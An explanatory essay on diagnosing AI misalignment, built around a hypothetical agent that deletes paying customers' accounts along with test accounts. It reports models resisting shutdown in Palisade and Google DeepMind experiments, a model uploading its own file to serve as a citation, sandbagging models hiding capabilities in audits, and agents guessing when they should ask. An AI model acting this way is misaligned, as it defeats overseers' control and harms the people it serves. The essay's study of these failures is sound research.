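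The definitions disagree about whether the unauthorised act must cause harm to count as an alignment failure. One of the cases OpenAI disclosed is similar. According to IT-Online, a user asked an unreleased model for the lakes larger than five million square metres, and the model worked out the correct answer with a short program. Its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user. The upload counts as misaligned behaviour, but it is much less clear whether the model had a conflicting goal. It may have thought that any citation would satisfy the user, or it may have cared only about appearing to meet the requirement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes what seems to be the same case and reports that the model "sought to cheat on the test", but the upload alone doesn't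 establish that aim. The upload is also potentially more harmful than opening an empty folder, because a reader could mistake the model's own file for independent confirmation.

The coding agent has not failed under any definition that requires something to have gone wrong. Shah and colleagues' definition requires harm, so read literally it classes the agent as "not misaligned yet", although they also write of "misaligned goals" and would surely want to know about this agent. The operator has good reason to want to know too, because the good code depends on strict reviews, which the company may well relax once the agent has a good record.

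## Establishing what was wanted and whether the system should have asked

When the company investigates the deletion, it already knows that 300 customers have lost their accounts, which makes its instruction seem clearer than it was. Whoever judges the failure should therefore begin by writing down what "remove old test accounts" would have meant to a reasonable reader who saw the same records as the agent and didn't know the outcome. If possible, the company should give the instruction and a copy of the database to a colleague who hasn't heard about the accident and ask which accounts they would delete.

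Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of how agents cope with unclear tasks, divide the information in a task into three kinds, which make good headings for this note:

- The goal is the result the operator wants. Here it is a database without old test accounts.
- The context is what the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as how the database marks test accounts and how long an account must lie unused to count as old.
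- The constraints are what the agent may not do along the way. Nobody told the agent to leave paying customers alone, but any reasonable reader would have assumed it.

Huang and colleagues score agents against every constraint of the original task, including those the researchers removed from the instructions. This is a sensible way to measure how much unclear instructions hurt performance, but it would be too strict for assigning blame. A judge should hold the agent to an unstated rule only if a reasonable reader would have inferred it.

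The note should also record whose wishes took priority. Suppose an engineer asked the agent to delete more than 100 accounts before lunch, but company policy required a manager's approval for deleting that many. If the agent could see the policy, and the policy outranked the engineer, going ahead without approval was wrong even if the engineer would have been delighted. Letting the agent work out the order of priority for itself is risky. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which studies machines that act for several people with different wishes, warns that people may act strategically, making it harder for the machine to learn what each of them wants.

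### The dispute over shutdown instructions

An unclear ranking of instructions can easily look like a wrong aim, as a 2025 dispute shows. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models prevented the shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported the claim that the models might be developing a "survival drive".

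Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and varied the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these rates, each from 1,000 runs:

| What the model was told | Share of runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
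| Allowing the shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the way to comply is to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No clarification, but the shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The first figure is so low partly because the team counted a run as non-compliant if the model did anything except immediately request the next problem, even if it tried to hand in the answers early. Palisade had counted only the runs in which a model prevented the shutdown. The clearest wording also produced full compliance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

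The team read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. In runs where it was warned and still failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the maths or at least save its work. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might not be part of the real challenge. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, and that the behaviour pointed more to a risk of accidents than to misalignment. They acknowledged that the models might still have a mild preference for staying on.

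While the Google DeepMind team was still preparing its post, Palisade published further tests in which clearer wording helped but did not always remove the resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of Palisade's thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, had resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was also told that compliance mattered even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Live Science reports that, under apparently the same wording, Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the instruction's placement as well as its wording, so the two accounts may describe different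 placements.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its version of the experiment and found that they worked less well than its own. It took this as more evidence that the models were sensitive to phrasing. Palisade accepted that ambiguity could play a part but did not think it explained everything. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which might teach some models to put completing tasks ahead of carefully following instructions.

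Under the intent definition, Palisade's suggestion matters more than whether the models want to survive. If a model understood that its operator put the shutdown first but kept working because training had rewarded finishing tasks, it would be misaligned even if it didn't care about being switched off. If it believed the operator cared more about the maths, continuing would be a mistake rather than misalignment.

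We can't tell from the rates alone which of these happened, since a rise in compliance after rewording does not show that the first wording would have confused a reasonable reader. A person who had not been told about a shutdown in advance could well have thought that the maths came first. But few people told that they must comply with a shutdown would conclude that a maths exercise mattered more, so ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the remaining 16%. The last rewording also changed two things at once, by ranking the instructions and explaining how to comply. The team added the explanation because the model sometimes requested nothing, thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown, which means that some of the recorded non-compliance was an attempt to comply.

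Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in the comments on the post. He argued that today's models give explicit instructions a lot of weight, so a clear instruction can override a line of reasoning without removing it. The model may still have concluded that staying on would help it reach its goal. Neel Nanda of the Google DeepMind team replied that narrow reasoning about one task that a shutdown would interrupt was enough to explain the results. He saw no extra evidence in them that training had made the model protect itself in general. Habryka answered that the narrow reasoning was what worried him, because it would apply to many more tasks as models reasoned more.

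The same limit applies to rewording the instruction about the accounts. If the company adds "never delete a paying customer" and the agent then spares all 300, the company has learned that the agent obeys that rule, but not why it deleted those customers before. The company would learn more from a rewording that clarifies which accounts to remove without mentioning paying customers, such as "remove the accounts that our engineers created for testing". If the agent then spares the customers, the original wording probably misled it.

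### When a system should stop and ask

An agent that receives an unclear instruction doesn't have to guess. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano says that an aligned system should decide whether to ask by weighing how important the choice is to the operator, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. With numbers, this becomes a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

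p × L > c

Suppose the clean-up agent had reason to estimate a 5% chance that some of the 1,200 accounts belonged to customers, a $20,000 loss to the company if it deleted them, and a $5 cost in someone's time if it asked. The expected loss from going ahead would be 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, or 200 times the cost of asking. The agent should have asked unless the chance of error was below 5/20,000, or 0.025%.

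The rule assumes that the answer prevents the error. If the person answering had only an even chance of spotting the problem, the question would be worth 500 dollars, still far more than the five dollars it costs. The rule also doesn't justify asking about everything. Checking each of the 1,200 accounts separately would cost 6,000 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 1,000. A single question about the accounts with recent payments would avoid most of that expected loss for five dollars.

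Work on robots that learn people's preferences by asking uses the same test. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) derives a stopping condition under which the robot keeps asking only while the expected value of a question exceeds the burden of asking it. The method also favours questions that people find easy to answer. In longer jobs, the burden includes more than the minute spent replying. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents on long tasks, counts the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust it loses by asking too much.

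A judge has to estimate p and L from what the agent could see at the time, because after the accident the chance of error looks like 100% and every question seems worth asking. If the database showed recent payments on the 300 accounts, 5% is a low estimate of the chance of error. If it listed them as test accounts with no payments, the chance may have been so small that going ahead without asking was reasonable.

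### Assistance games

The rule follows from having the right aim and being uncertain about what that aim requires, so it doesn't need to be given to the agent as an extra instruction. Researchers have shown this with assistance games, which are mathematical models in which a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff but does not know at first what that payoff is. The machine treats what the person does or says as evidence about the payoff.

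The best-known example is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than either alternative, and it is more than both whenever the robot believes U could be either positive or negative.

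Suppose there is a 95% chance that the accounts are all test accounts. Deleting them is worth 100 dollars to the company if they are and costs it 20,000 if they are not, and asking first costs 5 dollars. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20,000 = −905 dollars on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. Asking, and deleting only with permission, is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90 dollars on average. This is 995 dollars better than going ahead, because asking avoids an expected loss of 1,000 dollars and costs 5. If the agent were certain that they were all test accounts, asking would only waste 5 dollars.

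Whether a robot has reason to defer depends on the human as well as the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot has less reason to defer when it is very sure what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. A robot that is too uncertain will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the human and the robot may see different things. Counterintuitively, a better-informed human sometimes gives the robot less reason to defer.

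Whether a question is adequate also depends on what the human can see. A manager who hasn't looked at the records will probably say yes to "May I delete 1,200 old test accounts?" An agent that had noticed the payments but didn't mention them would have asked for permission without giving the manager the information needed to decide.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still recommends that an assistant stay uncertain about the preferences of the person it serves and preserve that person's ability to correct, redirect or stop it. But developers don't produce today's language-model agents by solving an assistance game, and a proof about an ideal assistant doesn't show that a trained agent has the right aim or recognises its own uncertainty.

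### Three causes of silence

An ideal assistant would have asked about the accounts, so an agent that stayed silent must have differed from it. It may have been too certain, misjudged the downsides of asking or staying silent, or cared about something other than the company's interests.

In the simplest case, the agent did not notice that it was uncertain. It assumed the 300 accounts were test accounts and saw no reason to ask. Under the intent definition, this is a mistake, even if a more careful agent would have had doubts.

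An agent can also notice the uncertainty but wrongly decide not to ask, perhaps because it overestimates how busy the staff are or how easily the company could restore a deleted account. Christiano says an aligned system can make this error too, and calls it a mistake "at the meta level", meaning a mistake about how to find out what the operator wants.

The third possibility is that the agent noticed the uncertainty, knew the company would want it to ask, and went ahead because asking would have scored worse than finishing the job. This is misalignment, because the agent put its score ahead of what it believed the company wanted. It would be misalignment even if all 1,200 accounts had turned out to be test accounts.

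Training can also stop an agent from asking without leaving any such reasoning behind. If asking was never rewarded, the agent may no longer consider it. The intent definition does not clearly classify this case, for the reason Kosoy gave about systems whose behaviour the operator's wishes never seem to influence. Shah and colleagues would be more likely to call it misalignment, since the harm comes from the agent's training.

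### How often agents ask, and whether it helps

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI took tasks that models could do, removed important details and gave the models a tool for questioning a simulated user, which was another language model that knew the missing details. How often they asked depended heavily on the model and the type of work. On tasks that required several software tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

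Asking usually helped. The researchers counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On the tool tasks, being able to ask raised the share solved by 21 to 32 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 78%, still short of the 100% it reached with full instructions. On office tasks the gains were only 4 to 7 points. On software repairs GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked, stayed at 79%. A low rate of asking is not a fault in itself, since Sonnet had the best result of the models tested before any questions, and an agent could work out the missing detail for itself in many of the altered repair tasks.

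AI systems can also ask too many questions. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that as the number of questions rose, performance often levelled off or fell and the burden on the user grew. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a newer test, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to raise a problem when they should.

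Developers can train agents to judge better when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) presents one training method and reports that its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. The agent also judged correctly whether it needed to ask in just under 84% of cases on a mixture of vague and clear instructions. Methods with similar rates of asking differed a good deal on this second measure, because an agent can score well on the first by asking about everything.

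The benchmark by Huang and colleagues is larger and uses newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It covers 20,160 runs on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the complete version. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate was only 2.1 points lower, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points. In the deleted-accounts case, the agent likewise finishes the job but breaks a rule that nobody spelled out.

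The agents in this benchmark received no replies to their questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same model and software's average result on the complete version. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken constraints. It suggests that agents mostly ask when an unclear goal keeps them from continuing, and that they usually don't ask in the runs where they break an unclear rule, because a missing prohibition doesn't stop them from working.

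Vague wording may be worse than a plain gap in this respect. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make them notice that something was missing. Huang and colleagues found lower success when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, which seems to point the other way. But they estimated that replies would have raised success more when information was missing, and for goals the increase was large enough to reverse the order. "Old test accounts" is vague but has no obvious gap, so the agent could easily have failed to notice that it was uncertain.

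### Why grading rewards guessing

The way developers and testers grade an agent can teach it to stay silent when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains the incentive. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

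OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 2.7 points and give about 997 wrong dates, but it will still rank above a model that always answers "I don't know", which will score nothing.

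The same grading gives no credit for asking what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but could rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer containing false statements. A version of the work has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

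They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, and a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

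The clean-up agent needed to be 99.975% sure before deleting without asking. To reflect the company's costs, a grader would have to subtract 3,999 points for a wrong deletion if it gave one point for a correct deletion made without asking. A grader that gives zero for both a wrong deletion and stopping to ask doesn't penalize wrong deletions.

OpenAI's published results for two of its models show how much this choice matters. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

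Scoreboards encourage developers to build models that guess, though they don't change a model's weights, and OpenAI says they don't directly cause hallucinations. Training can also reward guessing directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who grade answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. If a developer trains an agent with an automatic check of whether it finished the job, and nobody is there to answer questions, stopping to ask gets the same score as failing.

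The theory doesn't fully cover unclear instructions. Kalai and colleagues set aside errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as misreading a question about phones from a user who meant landlines. A bad incentive also doesn't show why a particular agent stayed silent. In its published guidance, OpenAI prefers that its models ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong, so a model that knowingly guesses to improve its score goes against its developer's stated wishes. A model that learned to guess and never registers any doubt is much harder to classify.

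### Telling the causes apart

The company should first check whether the agent was able to ask. Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked varied more with the harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, than with the model. If the harness had no way to send a question, or told the agent to work without interruption, the lack of a question may reflect a choice by whoever set up the harness.

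If the agent could have asked, the company can rerun the job on copies of the database, stop the agent before it deletes anything, and ask it how likely each account is to belong to a customer. If the agent rates the 300 accounts no higher than the rest, it probably never noticed the problem. Higher ratings are weaker evidence that it did notice, because the question may prompt a doubt that the agent didn't have the first time.

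To find out whether the agent misjudged how disruptive it would be to ask, the company can change what it tells the agent about people's availability. Pu and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 300 attempts. The model asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. If the clean-up agent asks about the customers as soon as it learns that a manager is available, it probably overestimated how disruptive asking would be.

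Testing for the influence of a score takes more care, because a well-meaning agent may treat the score as a clue to what the company wants. The company should therefore state the same wishes in every run, for example that the agent should ask whenever a customer might be affected. In half the runs, it can add that an automatic grader will mark any question as a failed job. If the agent asks only in the runs without this addition, it is probably letting the score override the company's stated wishes. It might instead suspect a test and assume that the grader reflects what the company wants, so its written reasoning is worth reading. If the agent writes that it is unsure whether customers would be affected, and that a question would count as an incomplete job, that would be strong evidence of misalignment.

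Even an agent that had no way to ask could have deleted only the 900 accounts it was sure of and listed the other 300 in its report. That would have barely inconvenienced the company. If the agent had doubts about those 300 accounts, having no one to ask does not excuse deleting them, let alone leaving the doubts out of the report.

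## Testing whether the system could have done better

The company wanted 900 test accounts deleted and 300 customers left alone. It now has to find out whether its agent could have done that, because the failure is evidence about the agent's aims only if the agent was able to succeed.

### The Codex definition

OpenAI researchers turned this idea into a test that people can run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe Codex, a model that completes computer code and that OpenAI trained on public software from the website GitHub. In an appendix, they call a model intent misaligned if it outputs B in some case where the user would prefer A, and if it is both

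- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The user in this definition plays the part of the operator.

"Capable" includes latent abilities, which a model has but doesn't normally show. Chen and colleagues give two ways to establish one. The first is to get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on much less data than pretraining used, or changing its internal parts directly ("model surgery"). Other techniques also count if they draw on what is already in the model without adding to it. The second is to show that the model can do a different task that requires the same ability. For example, if the clean-up agent draws up correct monthly invoices from the same database, it must be able to pick out paying customers.

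To meet the requirement to distinguish situations, the agent must be able to tell what the user wants, not just sort accounts correctly. To test this, the company could write twenty instructions, ten from a firm that is closing down and wants every account deleted and ten from a firm that wants only its test accounts deleted, and ask the agent which is which. An agent that mixes them up might delete customers' accounts because it mistakes every clean-up for a closure. The condition requires only that the agent could draw this distinction, and whether it did so on the day depends on what it knew.

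Chen and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient for intent misalignment, and they concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties". Their two ways of establishing ability are also sufficient but not necessary, since a model may have an ability that neither method reveals. In the main text, they go further than in the appendix and write that a system that fails because it lacks the ability "is not misaligned; it is just incompetent", which makes ability a necessary condition for misalignment as well.

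The appendix is right to claim less. Suppose the assistant who favoured a relative's hotel was booking in a week when every better hotel was full. The assistant could not have done better but still had the wrong aim. The bad room is therefore no evidence against the assistant, but being unable to do better doesn't show that the assistant had good intentions.

The conditions are probably also insufficient, at least for misalignment in Christiano's sense. An accountant who can add and knows that the client wants the right total may still add up a column wrongly at the end of a long day. She meets both conditions, but her mistake is only a slip. An agent that skips a check in the middle of a long job may have slipped in the same way. Meeting the conditions rules out lack of skill as an explanation, but not inattention.

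### The buggy-code experiment

Chen and colleagues used the definition to test whether Codex writes worse code after reading code with mistakes in it. They took 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with automatic tests, and wrote subtly wrong solutions for 30 of them, using common bugs such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex then attempted each problem after reading three correctly solved examples, three subtly buggy ones, or none. The examples never included the problem it was attempting. Some prompts included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

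Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues show the gap in a chart but don't give a number for it. They took the better code after correct examples as proof that Codex could write it. They assumed that someone could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction, and relied on this to show that it could tell when the user wanted correct code.

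Chen and colleagues considered one rival explanation especially important. If the buggy examples were very unlike anything in the training data, they might have left Codex unable to write good code. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code. But the objection applies to any test of this kind, since a system may be able to do something in one setting but not in another. The company should therefore test its agent on a copy of the real database, with the same tools and the same long list of other tasks.

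Rohin Shah praised the experiment in his Alignment Newsletter because Codex seemed to "know" how to do what people wanted without being "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that Codex had learned to continue text, so following bugs with more bugs was its intended behaviour. Shah answered that he cared whether Codex solved his problem, not what it was trained to do. He added that he was claiming only that Codex wasn't motivated to help, not that it had some other goal.

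Under Shah's wording, even a digit recogniser would count as misaligned. The Codex conditions exclude it because it can't tell what its user wants. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear how far models like Codex have intentions at all, so the commenter's objection to calling Codex misaligned in Christiano's sense is fair. The objection is weaker for today's agents, which developers train to carry out instructions.

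Later research confirmed that bugs in the prompt lead models to write worse code, though in a somewhat different task. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete programs that already contained a potential bug. A single potential bug cut the pass rate of one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, by more than half, and the fixes they tried left a significant gap. Part of the drop may be because the task is harder, since the model has to work around the bug as well as finish the program. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) suggests another cause. Public code contains both the faulty and the corrected versions of many programs, and a model may have memorised the faulty one. Such a model might still be able to write the correct version, but the only way to find out is to try to get it to do so.

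### A clearer prompt

Elicitation means trying to get the best out of a model, and the easiest method is to reword the prompt. Suppose the company restores a copy of the database and repeats the original instruction with one reminder, to check each account's last-login date. The agent now separates live accounts from test accounts in 19 of 20 runs. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 75%, but the agent clearly has the skill.

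This conclusion depends on the reminder not having supplied the capability itself. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. The model possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

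The reminder about login dates is closer to the request than to the dictionary, because the agent still had to find the dates, decide what they implied and apply that to 1,200 accounts. Giving the agent a list of the 300 customers would have been like supplying the dictionary, because the list would have replaced that work.

However, the reminder supplied the one step that the agent had left out. A reminder would help an agent that never thought of checking the dates, but it would also help one that thought of it and didn't bother. The 19 successes therefore rule out "it can't tell them apart" as an explanation, but they don't show whether the agent failed to think of the check or chose to skip it.

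### Repeated sampling

If no prompt works reliably, the company can run the same prompt many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, often written pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that Codex solved at very different rates, and the formula shows how much repetition adds to each.

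| Chance of success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Over the whole of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

The advantage of repeated sampling over further training is that it can't add anything new to the model. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) points out that a sampling method can only rearrange, across attempts, what a model can already do. On this basis, *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) treats one success in several attempts as a sign of latent ability.

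One success may also be luck. A model that guesses blindly on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Sorting 1,200 accounts correctly by luck is very unlikely, so a single success on that task is much stronger evidence of ability.

Succeeding over many attempts also depends on recognising which attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from an improved version of Codex. When they used automatic tests to pick out a working program, the model solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. For many problems, then, the model could write a correct program, but choosing by probability did not find it. The clean-up agent had one attempt on a live database and no tests for selecting a correct action.

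Researchers who need a cutoff choose one and acknowledge that it is a choice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls a problem out of reach if the chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples is 40% or less, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. It calls problems with per-attempt success rates between that level and 10% "rare-but-recoverable". The paper notes that these thresholds are not fundamental constants.

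Judging a failure doesn't require a cutoff for ability, because ability matters by degrees. Suppose an agent with a wrong aim would always delete the customers. A well-meaning agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs would delete them 5% of the time, so the deletion is 20 times as likely under the wrong aim. A well-meaning agent that succeeds once in 100 runs would delete them 99% of the time, so the deletion is almost no evidence of a wrong aim, even though the agent counts as able in Chen and colleagues' latent sense. The factor of 20 is an upper limit, because it comes from runs with the reminder, and a well-meaning agent might fail more often without one.

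Agents may also need more steps as well as more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures success for a given number of attempts and depth of interaction, and allowing more of either can never lower the score. If the harness stopped the company's agent before it could look up the login dates, the company should allow it more steps before judging its skill.

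### Fine-tuning on a few examples

When prompts and repetition both fail, the company can train the agent on a few accounts that someone has sorted correctly. Greenblatt and colleagues studied how well this works by building models that they knew had a hidden skill. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password.

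On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models of this type. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer both worked fairly well, but altering the model's internal activity was ineffective. Work on that last approach continues. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on particular components of the network.

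But if the agent succeeds only after training, it may have learned the skill from the examples. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether it did. The definition requires a technique to use "much less data than pretraining", which still allows a lot of data, and to draw on latent abilities, which assumes that someone can already tell those from new ones. Greenblatt and colleagues define possession by prompts alone, so a skill that appears only after fine-tuning doesn't count. An investigator could therefore call the same agent able under one definition and unable under the other.

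An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute shows that the results can be hard to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. A second team had to find those two. It judged one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also use training. Training on one correct demonstration of a task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance on it. But this sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been sandbagging.

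Researchers have since tried to measure how much a model takes from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent skill and a missing one can look identical before training. Their measure starts from surprise, the number of bits −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They add up the surprise at each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

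excess description length = total surprise during training − n × average surprise afterwards

Suppose an agent starts out guessing whether each account is live, so its surprise is one bit per example. After two examples its surprise drops to 0.1 bits and stays there. Its total over 20 examples is 3.8 bits, and subtracting 20 × 0.1 shows that it has absorbed 1.8 bits. A second agent needs 1,000 examples to reach the same level, with an average surprise of 0.5 bits, so it has absorbed 500 − 100 = 400 bits. The two agents end up equally good, but the first very probably had most of the skill before it saw any examples.

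Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But neither result shows that an agent already had a skill whenever a little information is enough to bring it out, because a new fact can also take little information to teach. If the company marks its test accounts with a private code, one example may teach the agent what the code means.

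In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden tendencies rather than skills, but the same kind of comparison helps here. They trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of three kinds of bad behaviour while letting only a fraction of the trainable weights change. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced for the false claims, and 0% for the other two behaviours. Training all the weights removed the difference. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

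The company could borrow the idea by giving the same few examples to its agent and to a similar model known to lack the skill. If both improve equally fast, the examples probably taught them the skill. If only the agent improves, it probably already had the skill.

### Why inability is harder to show

One clear success can establish that a system is able to do something, but repeated failure can't establish that it is unable. Greenblatt and colleagues note that there may always be a hard-to-find prompt that would have worked. Even for a single prompt, failing all 100 of 100 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Because nobody could reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability, the rules of Taylor and colleagues' game did not let the honest models score more than five percentage points below the models they came from.

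Failed training is also inconclusive, because the training itself may be at fault. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations that were often wrong, performance stayed lower however many they used. Their reinforcement learning without demonstrations did poorly on maths when the locked model was so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. Their successes may also overstate how well the methods work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that recovering a skill from a model where this is easy is weak evidence that the method would work on more capable models. But if every attempt fails, the model may no longer have the skill.

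If the company's agent fails with a dozen sensible prompts, over hundreds of runs, and after training on good examples, the company can still tentatively conclude that the agent lacks the skill, unless something else suggests that it is holding back. The investigator should record what was tried, so that the company can revise this conclusion if the agent later succeeds.

Inability is easy to show when the agent did not have the information it needed. If only the sales team knew that the 300 customers paid, the agent could not have picked them out except by luck, whatever prompt or training on other accounts it was given. The company can confirm this by checking its own records and what the agent had access to.

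## Finding out whether the system knew

Suppose the company has shown that its agent can tell customers from test accounts. The log also shows that, before deleting anything, the agent ran a query that returned the last-login dates of all 1,200 accounts. The 300 customers had logged in within the past month, and the test accounts had been idle for years. This suggests that the agent knew what it was deleting, but doesn't establish it.

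Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment when a system causes it knowingly. The intent definition doesn't mention knowledge, but what the agent knew still matters. An agent can have a wrong aim without ever considering the company's wishes, but knowingly acting against those wishes is much clearer evidence of a wrong aim.

### What "knew" can mean

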